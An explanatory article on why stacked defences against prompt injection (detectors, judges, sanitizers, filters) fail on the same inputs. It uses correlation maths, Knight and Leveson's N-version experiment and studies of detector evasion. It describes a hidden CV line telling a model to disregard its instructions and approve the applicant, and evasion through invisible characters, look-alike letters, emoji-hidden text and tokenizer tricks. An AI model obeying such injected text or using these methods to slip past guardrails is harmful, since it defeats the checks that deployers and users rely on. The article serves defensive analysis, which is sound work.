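# Why defences against prompt injection fail on the same adversarial inputs

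## Prompt injection, the defences against it and the argument for stacking them

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. The attacker puts text where the model will read it, and the model follows that text as if it came from the developer or the user. In a direct injection, the user types the text. In an indirect injection, the text is inside something the model processes for the user, such as a web page, an email or a search result.

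In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described an imaginary recruitment tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer's prompt tells a model to score whether each CV meets the job's requirements, and the software pastes the candidate's CV underneath. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to disregard its instructions and approve the CV for interview. The recruiter cannot see this text, but if the model obeys it, the model will approve the CV whether or not it meets the requirements.

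A jailbreak is a different attack, in which a prompt is meant to make a model produce content that its developer trained it to refuse. The person typing it is usually the attacker. The candidate's hidden line contains no request for such content. Approving an applicant is routine, and the recruiter may want the tool to do it many times a day. The request is wrong only because the candidate made it. A defence that checks for harmful content may therefore miss an injected CV, and results from jailbreak tests do not automatically apply to injection.

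Security engineers dealt with a similar problem in databases. In SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old, a visitor types a database command into a field of a web form and the database runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, which keeps the visitor's text separate from the command so that the database never runs that text as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent, because it receives the developer's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next from all of it. Developers can make an attack less likely to work by training the model to give some instructions priority or by marking the untrusted part of the prompt. But the model still has no built-in separation between instructions and data, and David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a remedy as complete as the parameterised query. Google's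 security team takes a similar view of its own products. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that this is not the kind of problem one "solves" before moving on.

### The defences, followed through one email

Nobody can remove the weakness from the model, so developers put checks around it. Each check is called a layer, or guardrail, and the layers that protect one system form a stack. Suppose the candidate emails the CV, and the recruiter's assistant can read the inbox, score applicants and send invitations.

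A rule layer might examine the email first, using a deterministic check such as pattern matching rather than a learned model. It compares the email with a list of phrases from earlier attacks. Google uses such rules for quick fixes because engineers can change a configuration faster than they can retrain a model. David C is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

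The next defence is a detector, a classifier that labels text as malicious or benign. Developers train it on examples, so it can recognise wordings that are not on any list. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes detectors that examine the emails and files that Gemini, the company's assistant, retrieves to answer a user's question. The system leaves out any items that look malicious and answers from the rest, or blocks the response if they all do.

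A sanitizer removes or rewrites suspicious parts of a text before the model reads it. Here it could delete the hidden line and pass on the visible CV, so the recruiter doesn't lose a whole application over one sentence. It would do less against a visible instruction in the cover letter, because there is no odd formatting to strip out.

The model then receives what remains of the email, and some defences change how it treats that text. Google surrounds the content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any instructions in the content. Microsoft (2025) uses hardened system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) and a technique called Spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest.

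An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to decide whether an input, output or action is safe. If the model decides to invite the candidate anyway, a judge could compare the planned invitation with the recruiter's request and flag that the candidate lacks a required qualification. A judge can cover situations nobody wrote a rule for, but because it is also a language model, the hidden line can influence its verdict too if its prompt includes the candidate's email.

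An output filter checks what the model produces before the system shows, sends or executes it. Google's filters remove suspicious links from Gemini's answers and block images from outside addresses, because requesting one can send private data to an attacker's server. Google calls the image check a sanitizer, although it works on the output. Microsoft likewise uses deterministic rules to block known methods of extracting data. One component can therefore be an output filter because of where it sits and also a rule layer because of how it decides. Finally, the assistant may ask the recruiter to confirm the invitation. Google requires confirmation for certain risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.

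The layers differ in whether their behaviour can be guaranteed. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) places enforcement mechanisms on a scale from hard to soft. Hard mechanisms are deterministic and often come with guarantees, as when an access control system denies the assistant permission to send any email. Soft mechanisms, such as detectors and judges, rely on learned models and can fail unpredictably. Instructions in a prompt are also soft, and Baracaldo calls them "Pretty Please" enforcement. She finds it suitable to combine hard and soft mechanisms in some cases, for instance by using a list of forbidden words alongside a classifier for hateful speech. However, a hard rule can still fail if its definition is incomplete. A blocklist of email addresses, for example, will let through any address that nobody thought to add.

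### The multiplication argument and the exact formula

A layer's miss rate is the share of malicious inputs that it lets through. A stack's joint miss rate is the share that every layer lets through. The usual argument for stacking is that the joint miss rate is the product of the layers' miss rates. If a detector misses 10% of malicious emails and a judge also misses 10%, the judge should catch 90% of the emails that the detector missed, so only 1% should get past both.

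The argument for stacking defences looks stronger as layers are added. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply failure rates in the same way for a direct injection that the model refuses 60% of the time, an input classifier stops 70% of the time and an output filter stops 50% of the time. The share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%. They chose these figures for illustration and did not measure them on any product.

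Multiplying miss rates is correct only when the misses are independent, meaning that an email which fools the detector is no more likely than any other to fool the judge. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, set out the exact relation for two layers that check the same input. Write p₁ and p₂ for the two miss rates:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

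φ (phi) is the correlation between two yes/no outcomes, here whether the first layer missed an input and whether the second layer missed it. It is 0 when the misses are independent and 1 when the two layers miss exactly the same inputs. The formula holds however the layers work, because it is the definition of correlation rearranged. The joint miss rate minus p₁p₂ is the covariance of the two outcomes, the square root is the product of their standard deviations, and φ is the covariance divided by that product.

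If two layers each miss 10%, p₁p₂ is 0.01 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| φ | Joint miss rate | Malicious emails past both layers, out of 1,000 | Share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46 | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 100% |

A correlation of 0.4 does not sound extreme, yet it lets through more than four times as many emails as the multiplication argument predicts.

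Some limits hold whatever φ is. An email that gets past both layers has got past each of them, so the joint miss rate can never exceed the smaller of the two miss rates. At the other end, the share of emails that at least one layer misses is p₁ + p₂ minus the joint rate, and that share cannot be more than 100%. Together these give:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(p₁, p₂)

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks can thus have a joint miss rate anywhere from 0 to 10%. The joint rate is zero only if each layer catches everything the other misses, which corresponds to a slightly negative correlation of about −0.11 between their misses. If two layers miss 70% and 60% of attacks, at least 30% of all attacks must get past both, however different the layers are.

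The upper limit also shows why a low φ can mislead. Suppose a detector misses 10%, a rule layer misses 50%, and every email that gets past the detector also gets past the rule layer. The rule layer then adds no protection, but φ is only 0.33, because two outcomes can have a correlation of 1 only if they are equally common. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore warn against comparing φ between pairs of layers with different miss rates without adjusting for the difference. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate, so a tester has to count how many inputs get past all the layers.

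Miss rates and φ depend on the collection of attacks tested as well as on the layers. A detector that misses 10% of last year's attack emails may miss most of a collection written to evade it. In a mixed collection, the layers' misses can also be correlated simply because some attacks are harder than others for every layer.

### Three meanings of failing on the same inputs

People who claim that two defences fail together may be describing quite different experiments. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions before measuring a seven-layer stack of jailbreak defences. For example, a tester might have a list of 100 attack goals, one of which is to get an unqualified candidate invited to interview.

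- **Separate attacks.** Do the same goals get past each layer when the attacker works on each layer separately? The tester writes one email to beat the detector and another to beat the judge, then compares which goals succeeded.
- **One shared prompt.** Does a single prompt get past both layers? The tester gives the same email to the detector and to the judge and records both results.
- **The assembled stack.** What gets through when the attacker works against the whole system, with all its layers running in their real order?

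The formula for the joint miss rate applies when both defences are tested on the same prompt, because it requires a result from each defence for every input. Attacking the defences separately gives results for two different inputs that share only a goal.

Suppose the tester beats the detector on all 100 goals with fluent, ordinary prose, and beats the judge on all 100 with strange strings of characters. The two layers then appear to have identical weaknesses, because both fail on every goal. But the detector might flag every strange string and the judge might catch every piece of fluent prose, in which case none of the 200 emails would get past both. Attacking the layers separately is sure to give the same result as testing them on shared prompts only if attacks transfer perfectly, meaning that an email made to defeat one layer always defeats the other. The reverse can also happen, where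 the layers fail on mostly different goals when attacked separately but on many of the same shared prompts. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that an earlier version of their work mistakenly described defences as failing on the same inputs when the inputs were different by construction.

Testing each defence separately on the same prompts does not establish how secure the full stack is either. The tester tries only a fixed set of prompts, but an attacker facing the whole system can keep searching for an email that gets past every layer, and may find one even if the set contained none. The search may also be harder than the separate results suggest, because wording that looks innocent to the detector may be too mild to steer the model.

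Layers in sequence also do not all receive the same text. If the sanitizer deletes half of a suspicious passage, the judge reads a cleaner email than the candidate sent, and the deleted half may have held the clue that would have made the judge flag the email. Testing the judge on the original email would miss this. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that overlapping the results of separate tests does not predict how the assembled stack performs, which could be better or worse than the overlap suggests.

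### The case for layering and the shared-failure objection

Defence in depth, which long predates language models, means protecting a system with several safeguards so that it stays safe when some of them fail. Dung and Mai explain it with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. Nuclear plants, for example, need reliable normal operation as well as surveillance and emergency procedures in case that fails.

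Advocates of layering defences for language models favour it because no single defence is good enough. Microsoft advises developers to assume that indirect injection is inevitable and to design systems that contain it and respond to it. On this view, later layers limit the harm from injections that earlier ones miss. An output filter that stops private data from leaving does not have to recognise the injected text, so clever wording in an email does not help the attacker get past it. David C makes a related case for deterministic limits on what a system can do, and adds that attackers usually have to refine their attempts. A system that logs failed tool calls may expose attackers during that process. Google argues that each further layer pushes attackers towards methods that are easier to spot or that take more resources.

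Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second layer reduces the joint miss rate whenever it blocks anything that the first layer admits, even if the layers' failures are not independent. In the example with φ at 0.4, the second layer lowers the rate from 10% to 4.6%. That cut of 5.4 percentage points is 60% of the 9-point cut that independent layers would have given. A security team can also measure what a layer contributes without estimating φ. Gavish describes simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other Google applications, which the company runs with a given defence switched on and then off. The difference between the results is what that defence adds to the others. This measurement holds for the simulated attacks, which Google generates as variations on attacks it has already catalogued, and a new kind of attack could give a different result.

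This is a good argument for adding layers, but it doesn't establish how much a deployer can rely on them. Dung and Mai point out that if their ten techniques always fail in the same conditions, the chance of failure is 0.1, the same as for a single technique. Multiplying the failure rates would give one in ten billion, which underestimates the risk by a factor of a billion. A deployer who believes the smaller number may let the assistant send emails unsupervised.

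The objection also changes which layer is worth adding. Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour a technique that fails more often over a more reliable one, if its failures overlap less with those of the techniques already in use. If one detector misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that also misses 10%, with misses that correlate with the first's at 0.8, gives a joint miss rate of 8.2% under the two-layer formula. Adding an independent check that misses 30% instead gives a joint miss rate of 3%.

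Every layer will also sometimes block or refuse a harmless request, which counts as a false refusal. In the illustrative model by Darapaneni and colleagues, input and output filters together turn away 4.9% of legitimate requests. A layer can add false refusals of its own even if it misses mostly the same attacks as another layer.

How far the objection applies to injection defences is an empirical question that Dung and Mai do not settle. They study alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and compare seven techniques by reasoning about the conditions in which each would fail. In what they call an exploratory analysis, they find that three of the cheaper techniques share almost all their weaknesses, mainly because they depend on the same standard training process. Darapaneni and colleagues suggest ways for defences to fail together that are more relevant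 to a stack of filters. A judge from the same model family as the assistant may accept the input that fooled the assistant, and two classifiers trained on English may both fail to parse Telugu written in Latin letters. They present these as known ways for defences to lack independence, but do not report how often either happens.

The objection is stronger here than in accident research because there is an attacker. Engineers who estimate how often two pumps fail together can treat the pumps' operating conditions as unknown but fixed. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that an attacker can choose inputs to a safeguard stack that target any weakness its layers share. They therefore advise treating any measurement made with a weak attacker as an upper bound on how different the layers are.

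## Why separately built components fail together: the Knight and Leveson experiment

Long before language models needed defences, software engineers multiplied the failure rates of separately built components to estimate how often they would fail together. In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write a program from the same specification. All the versions run on the same input, and a voter takes the majority answer. Advocates expected the programmers to make different mistakes, so that the correct versions would outvote a faulty one. Aircraft makers were using a two-version form in the 1980s, for example to control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), interest has revived because language models have made it cheap to produce many versions of one program.

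Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each student wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. A program entered the experiment once it had passed 200 random test cases. Each program was tested on a different set of 200, because a shared set might have removed the same bugs from all of them.

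Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 versions on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which in an earlier form had been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results was wrong. The programs were reliable by this strict standard. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

The hypothesis under test was that the versions fail independently. If it is true, the individual failure rates p₁ to p₂₇ determine how often two or more versions should fail on the same input:

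P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the versions failed independently at the rates Knight and Leveson observed, two or more would fail together on about 127 inputs in a million. The experiment found 1,255 such inputs, roughly ten times as many. The gap is about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs.

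Some pairs of programs failed together far more often than the overall figure suggests. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program, written on the other side of the country, failed on 936, including all of those 323. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably have had none in common. The correlation φ between their failures is only about 0.59 because their failure rates differ.

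The programs failed together partly because people find the same things hard. The programs had to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. This made one version fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first version failed in all 37 cases where the second did. Knight and Leveson blamed an incomplete grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

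However, a shared mistake did not always lead to shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is unsafe when the computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Conversely, many joint failures came from seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. So a developer cannot tell whether two components fail together just by comparing how they are built.

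### The criticism and the reply

The experiment drew years of criticism, nearly all of it from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with too few acceptance tests and too small a problem. A disciplined process, they said, would have removed most of the faults. They also cited a UCLA study of six versions, in which testers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs and only one pair of those faults was identical.

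In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA team had counted identical faults, whereas independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the team had tested for independence. They added that the 64-page UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left programmers less room to differ than Knight and Leveson's own short specification did.

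A later experiment led by NASA is stronger evidence than these arguments over method. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a process close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the team. According to Knight and Leveson, its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson had a stake in the dispute, but a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), also reports that later experiments gave similar results. The critics were right that the programs in the original experiment were small, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson themselves had said that the result might not extend to other applications.

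Majority voting still helped a great deal, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that extra versions are useless. A single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a three-version system with voting failed on 0.004%. If the versions had failed independently at the observed rates, the three-version figure would have been about 0.0001%, so the multiplication argument would have overstated the benefit more than thirtyfold. Littlewood and colleagues point out that these are averages, and that some three-version systems were less reliable than some single programs.

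### Why uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that components can fail together even if their developers have no contact and share no particular mistake. They treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. The same reasoning applies to the detectors that screen a recruiter's email. The difficulty of an attack email x, written θ(x), is the share of all the detectors developers might build that would miss it.

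Suppose two developers work separately, so that their detectors are two independent draws. For one particular email, the chance that both detectors miss it is θ(x) × θ(x), or θ(x)². To get the joint miss rate, average this over all the attack emails that arrive:

joint miss rate = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over emails and Var is the variance, which measures how much difficulty varies between emails. The second step rearranges the definition of variance. E[θ] is the average miss rate of one detector, so the multiplication argument gives E[θ]². The true figure adds the variance, which is never negative and is zero only if every email is equally difficult.

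If the first detector misses an email, the email is probably one of the hard ones, so the second detector is more likely to miss it too.

Suppose that 90% of attack emails are easy, with θ at 0.01, and that the other 10% are hard, with θ at 0.5. Then:

- E[θ] = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059, so one detector misses 5.9% of attacks.
- E[θ]² = 0.059² ≈ 0.0035, so independence predicts that 0.35% get past both.
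- E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0251, so 2.5% actually get past both.

The true joint miss rate is about seven times the predicted one, and φ is about 0.39. The detectors' misses are correlated in this example only because some emails are harder than others. A third detector lowers the joint miss rate to 1.25%, compared with a predicted 0.02%. Almost all the remaining attacks are hard ones, and each further detector catches only half of them.

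Shared failures matter even when the average failure rate is low. Eckhardt and Lee give an example in which the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000 and no input causes more than a tenth of the possible versions to fail. An engineer who assumed that versions fail independently would calculate that a majority vote of five brings the failure rate below one in a billion, but it actually takes 17.

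They also found that adding versions to a majority vote can make it worse if some inputs defeat more than half the population. This finding does not apply to a stack in which any one layer can block an email. Such a stack is closer to the reactor protection system that Littlewood and colleagues use as their standard case, where either of two channels can shut down the plant.

The formula gives the average over all the pairs that developers might have built. A particular pair can do better or worse, and two detectors from the same population might share no misses. Calculating θ for a new product would also take many separately built versions, which nobody has. Littlewood and colleagues therefore treat the model as a reason not to assume independence, and conclude that engineers have to measure how far two versions depend on each other.

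Redundant hardware can fail together in a similar way. In *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, Littlewood attributes these joint failures to operating conditions that make every component more likely to fail. Reliability engineers often summarise them with a beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that also affect its redundant counterparts. For software, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe the dependence between failures, because the chance of a joint failure probably varies from input to input. A single beta factor may not describe a stack of guardrails well for the same reason.

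### Why a different method is worth more than a second team

In Eckhardt and Lee's model both developers draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what happens when a manager makes them work differently, for instance by requiring different programming languages or test methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ₁ or θ₂, and the joint miss rate becomes:

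joint miss rate = E[θ₁]E[θ₂] + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The joint miss rate is then lower than it would be if the two methods failed independently.

We can see how much this matters by using the numbers from the email example for both methods. 10% of attack emails are hard for each method, which misses half of those and 1% of the rest. We change only how much the two sets of hard emails overlap.

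| Hard emails of one method that are also hard for the other | Joint miss rate | Attacks past both layers, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.51% | 251 |
| Half | 1.31% | 131 |
| One in ten, as chance would give | 0.35% | 35 |
| None | 0.11% | 11 |

Hiring a second team that works in the same way leaves the developer in the top row of the table, however carefully a manager keeps the teams apart. The result moves down the table only if different inputs are hard for the second layer. If two methods are of equal quality, using one for each layer cannot increase the joint miss rate on average. Because (θ₁ − θ₂)² is never negative, E[θ₁θ₂] cannot exceed the average of E[θ₁²] and E[θ₂²], which are the joint miss rates from using either method twice.

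Dung and Mai favour a less reliable layer if its failures overlap less, and the example shows how much less reliable that layer could be. A second detector from the same population misses about 43% of the attacks that got past the first, although it misses only 5.9% of all attacks. A check that missed 43% of all attacks, easy and hard alike, would be just as useful as a second layer. If the check missed 60%, the second detector would be the better choice. Littlewood and colleagues warn more generally that pairing a method with a very different but much less reliable one can be worse than using the better method twice.

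There is little evidence that engineers can achieve a negative covariance. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one from another experiment. In a review, Littlewood and colleagues call that other experiment rather contrived. They also caution that channels which measure different physical quantities may still share design faults, so a claim of low correlation needs evidence even there. Similarly, a developer who uses a sanitizer and an LLM judge still has to check whether the same emails defeat both, even though the two do different jobs.

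### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Only two inputs in a million made eight of Knight and Leveson's versions fail. That matters little if inputs are random, but an attacker who found those two inputs could send them every time.

Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue in *Redundancy and diversity in security* that probability models are valid for security, and that some basic insights from reliability research apply to areas such as intrusion detection. In the formulas above, E is an average over the inputs that arrive, and an attacker can change the mix of those inputs. If the attacker in the email example learns to recognise hard emails and sends only those, each of the two similar detectors misses 50% and the joint miss rate rises from 2.5% to 25%. Every email is now equally difficult, so the variance and φ are both zero and the misses are statistically independent. A tester who reported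 only φ would therefore record an improvement, even though the joint miss rate is ten times higher.

A real difference in method helps even more in this situation. If the two layers have no hard emails in common, an attacker who sends only emails that are hard for the first layer gets half of them past it. The second layer misses only 1% of those, so both layers miss 0.5% of the emails sent. The result is the same if the attacker sends only emails that are hard for the second layer.

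This assumes that the attacker can only choose from the kinds of email already in the example. The figures would not hold for an attacker who wrote new emails that were hard for both layers. Littlewood and colleagues point out that, even for ordinary software, engineers cannot predict reliability under one pattern of use from measurements made under another.

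## Six injection detectors tested on altered text

An attacker may be able to get one email past several detectors by changing the characters or words of an existing attack. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested this on six detectors in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, using 476 injection prompts and 78 jailbreak prompts. The researchers came from Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells security testing for AI systems.

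Microsoft runs one of the detectors, Azure Prompt Shield, as a closed service. The other five are open models, and three of those use a version of DeBERTa, a language model that developers often retrain as a classifier. Hackett and colleagues also measured how many unaltered malicious prompts each detector caught.

| Detector | Base model | Unaltered injections caught | Unaltered jailbreaks caught |
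|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield | Not public | 58.92% | 89.74% |
| Protect AI v1 | DeBERTa-v3 | 38.31% | 98.71% |
| Protect AI v2 | DeBERTa-v3 | 84.15% | No result |
| Meta Prompt Guard | Multilingual DeBERTa-v3 | 99.85% | 100% |
| Vijil Prompt Injection | ModernBERT | 99.08% | 100% |
| NeMo Guard Jailbreak | Classifier on text embeddings | No result | 87.17% |

These figures cover malicious prompts only, so a detector that flagged every text would score 100%. The high scores of Prompt Guard and Vijil do not show that either is good at telling attacks from ordinary email.

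The unaltered prompts already reveal something about shared misses. Prompt Shield missed 41.08% of the injections and Protect AI v1 missed 61.69%. These add up to 102.77%, so at least 2.77% of the injections must have got past both. If the misses were independent, the joint miss rate would be 25.3%, and it could be as high as 41.08%. One rate per detector cannot narrow this range any further. (The injection percentages in the table correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 650 but not out of 476, so this first measurement probably used a larger set than the tests with altered text.)

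The alterations fall into two classes. Character-level alterations follow a fixed rule, such as swapping letters for digits or for look-alikes from another alphabet, inserting invisible characters, or hiding text inside an emoji. Every detector can therefore receive the same altered prompt. Word-level alterations replace or misspell the words that most affect a detector's verdict. Those words differ between detectors, so two detectors may receive different versions of the same original prompt.

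### Why the model can read text that the detector misjudges

Before a detector or language model processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments from a fixed vocabulary. A classifier learns which combinations of tokens tend to occur in attacks. Microsoft (2026) describes how senders of phishing mail exploit tokenization by putting an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". The recipient still sees "funding", but a tokenizer may produce "fun", an unfamiliar symbol and "ding". Some alterations go much further and leave the model with text cut into single characters, as in the set-up of *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025).

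Hackett and colleagues point out that developers can train a detector on entirely different data from the model it protects, so the model may be able to interpret an alteration that was absent from the detector's training data. Detectors can also have tighter limits on input length and supported tokens. In the recruitment example, the detector would not recognise the candidate's altered instruction and would let the email through. The assistant might then interpret the instruction correctly and follow it.

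Stacking two detectors doesn't help against an alteration that both miss. Two companies can build their detectors without any contact and still both fail to account for the same alteration, much as several of Knight and Leveson's programmers forgot the same angle.

### Where the six detectors failed together and where they differed

Hiding text inside an emoji got every prompt past every detector, so stacking the detectors would not have caught any of the prompts. The correlation φ is undefined in this case because its formula divides zero by zero when the detectors' results never vary, so a tester who looked only for correlated misses would have no number to report for the worst result in the study.

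The detectors differed more on the other character-level alterations. Protect AI's second version cut the average evasion rate on injections to 20.26%. That average includes the emoji technique, so the average for the other techniques was lower. Any stack containing this detector would miss, on average, at most 20.26% of the same altered injections.

Both Protect AI versions use DeBERTa-v3, so the base model does not explain the improvement. Hackett and colleagues suggest that differences like this probably depend on each detector's training data. If so, detectors with similar training data could have similar gaps.

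Word-level changes produced the widest difference between detectors. They evaded Protect AI v1 in 95.18% of injection cases and Meta's Prompt Guard in only 2.76%, although both detectors use a form of DeBERTa. If both rates refer to the same 476 injections, Prompt Guard missed about 13 and Protect AI v1 caught about 23. The share that evaded both could then range from zero, if Protect AI v1 caught all 13 that Prompt Guard missed, to 2.76%, if it caught none of them. If the two detectors failed independently, the share would be 2.63%, close to the maximum.

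For this pair, including Prompt Guard in the stack matters far more than how the misses correlate. Even in the worst case, φ would be only about 0.04 because the two miss rates are far apart, which is the reason Alotaibi and Ahmed give for a low φ. These bounds apply to separate attacks on each detector, not to one altered email sent to both.

Hackett and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of one detector helps an attacker evade another. They used an open detector to rank the words in each prompt by their influence on its classification, then used that ranking to choose which words to alter in attacks on Azure Prompt Shield. An attacker cannot easily build such a ranking from Prompt Shield itself, because the service does not return confidence scores. The open detector's ranking produced mostly modest gains, and one technique was less successful with it.

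The two detectors therefore seem to react to some of the same words, but studying one helps an attacker against the other only to a limited extent. A count of altered prompts that defeat both would be stronger evidence of shared failure. Hackett and colleagues do not know why the rankings carry over, and they tested only one closed service, Prompt Shield.

All these rates measure how often a prompt evades a detector, but an attack also has to work on the model. The researchers made some checks, but acknowledge that they did not rigorously measure how the alterations affect what a prompt achieves. In one example, a word-level change turned a request for "sensitive" information about a patient into a request for "specific" information. The altered prompt evaded the detector but no longer asked for quite the same thing. The evasion rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how often the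 altered prompts would succeed, especially for text hidden in an emoji, which a model can follow only if it can decode it.

### Tokenizers that fail together

Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025), in *TokenBreak*, investigated whether a detector's tokenizer determines how easily altered text gets past it. The researchers, who work for HiddenLayer, another AI security company, tested nine classifiers, three each for prompt injection, spam and toxic comments. For each task, one classifier used BPE (byte pair encoding) as its tokenizer, one used WordPiece and one used Unigram. The researchers altered the texts by adding single ordinary letters to some of the words. The table gives the share of texts that a classifier originally caught but missed after alteration.

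| Tokenizer | Prompt injection | Spam | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 2.09% | 4.28% | 25.26% |
| WordPiece | 11.90% | 78.93% | 76.05% |
| Unigram | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The difference comes from how each method splits a word. BPE merges neighbouring characters according to rules learned in training, and WordPiece picks the longest matching fragment in its vocabulary. Both work from left to right, so an extra letter near the start can change the fragments that follow. Unigram compares the probabilities of different ways to split the whole word, so it can make the extra letter a separate token and leave the original word intact.

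In one case, Schulz and colleagues gave the same altered sentence to all three toxicity classifiers. The BPE and WordPiece classifiers missed it, but the Unigram classifier caught it. This is direct evidence that two detectors can fail on the same input. The percentages in the table cannot show how often that happens, because the software tailored its alterations to each classifier.

Because there was only one classifier for each combination of task and tokenizer, other differences between the classifiers could also have affected the results. To control for this, Schulz and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they put a Unigram tokenizer in front of the six vulnerable classifiers and translated its tokens into each classifier's vocabulary. The classifiers themselves stayed the same, and the attack's average success rate fell from 33.09% to 12.63%. The rate fell from 11.90% to 0.17%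 for the WordPiece injection detector, but only from 4.28% to 4.08% for the BPE spam classifier. The tokenizer therefore explains much of the weakness, but not all of it.

A developer who chose an injection detector by its tokenizer alone could end up with a worse one. The Unigram detector missed 64.4% of the original injection prompts. The WordPiece detector missed 41.2% of them, and about 48% in total after the attack. The prompts came from a public game in which players attack a chatbot, and some may not have been real attacks, which would make all the detectors look worse than they are. Still, the comparison shows that a detector's resistance to one alteration is a poor guide to how much it catches.

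Other alterations can also defeat detectors with Unigram tokenizers. DeBERTa detectors typically use these tokenizers, and hidden text got past all three DeBERTa detectors that Hackett and colleagues tested. Schulz and colleagues discuss a different attack aimed at Unigram tokenizers and at Llama Prompt Guard 2, Meta's later detector, but note that its altered prompts are often too garbled for the target model to interpret fully. An attacker facing both a WordPiece and a Unigram detector would need one text that defeats both and that the target model can still interpret. That should be harder than defeating either detector alone, which is a reason to prefer a stack with mixed tokenizers.

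There is little evidence that prompts altered with TokenBreak still work as injections. Schulz and colleagues gave two of them to a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which responded much as it had to the originals. This shows that the model could interpret the altered text, but neither prompt was a successful injection, even in its original form. The model refused one request and took the other too literally to reveal anything.

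### What normalisation repairs

Normalisation converts text to a standard form before a detector reads it, for instance by deleting invisible characters and replacing look-alike letters with the ones they imitate. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested its effect on detectors of AI-written text, which is a different task from detecting injections but involves the same kind of alterations. Inserting invisible characters reduced the documents' similarity to the originals to zero, measured by their three-character sequences. Normalisation raised the similarity to 0.999 and restored 97% of the documents exactly. Every detector then performed as it had on clean text.

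On this evidence, a high evasion rate with such characters mainly reflects a failure to clean the text first, and is a poor measure of the detector's quality. Some of the failures common to the six injection detectors could therefore have a single cause outside the classifiers, which normalising the text could fix. Normalisation added less than 0.5% to processing time in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), which tests defences against indirect injection in systems that retrieve documents.

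The standard Unicode conversion leaves a Cyrillic letter that looks like a Latin one unchanged because it is a separate letter, so developers have to add a table of look-alikes. Even then, normalisation can miss look-alikes inside text formatted as computer code. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another paper on detecting AI-written text, reports that normalising a detector's inputs helped, but normalising its training data removed the altered examples it could have learned from.

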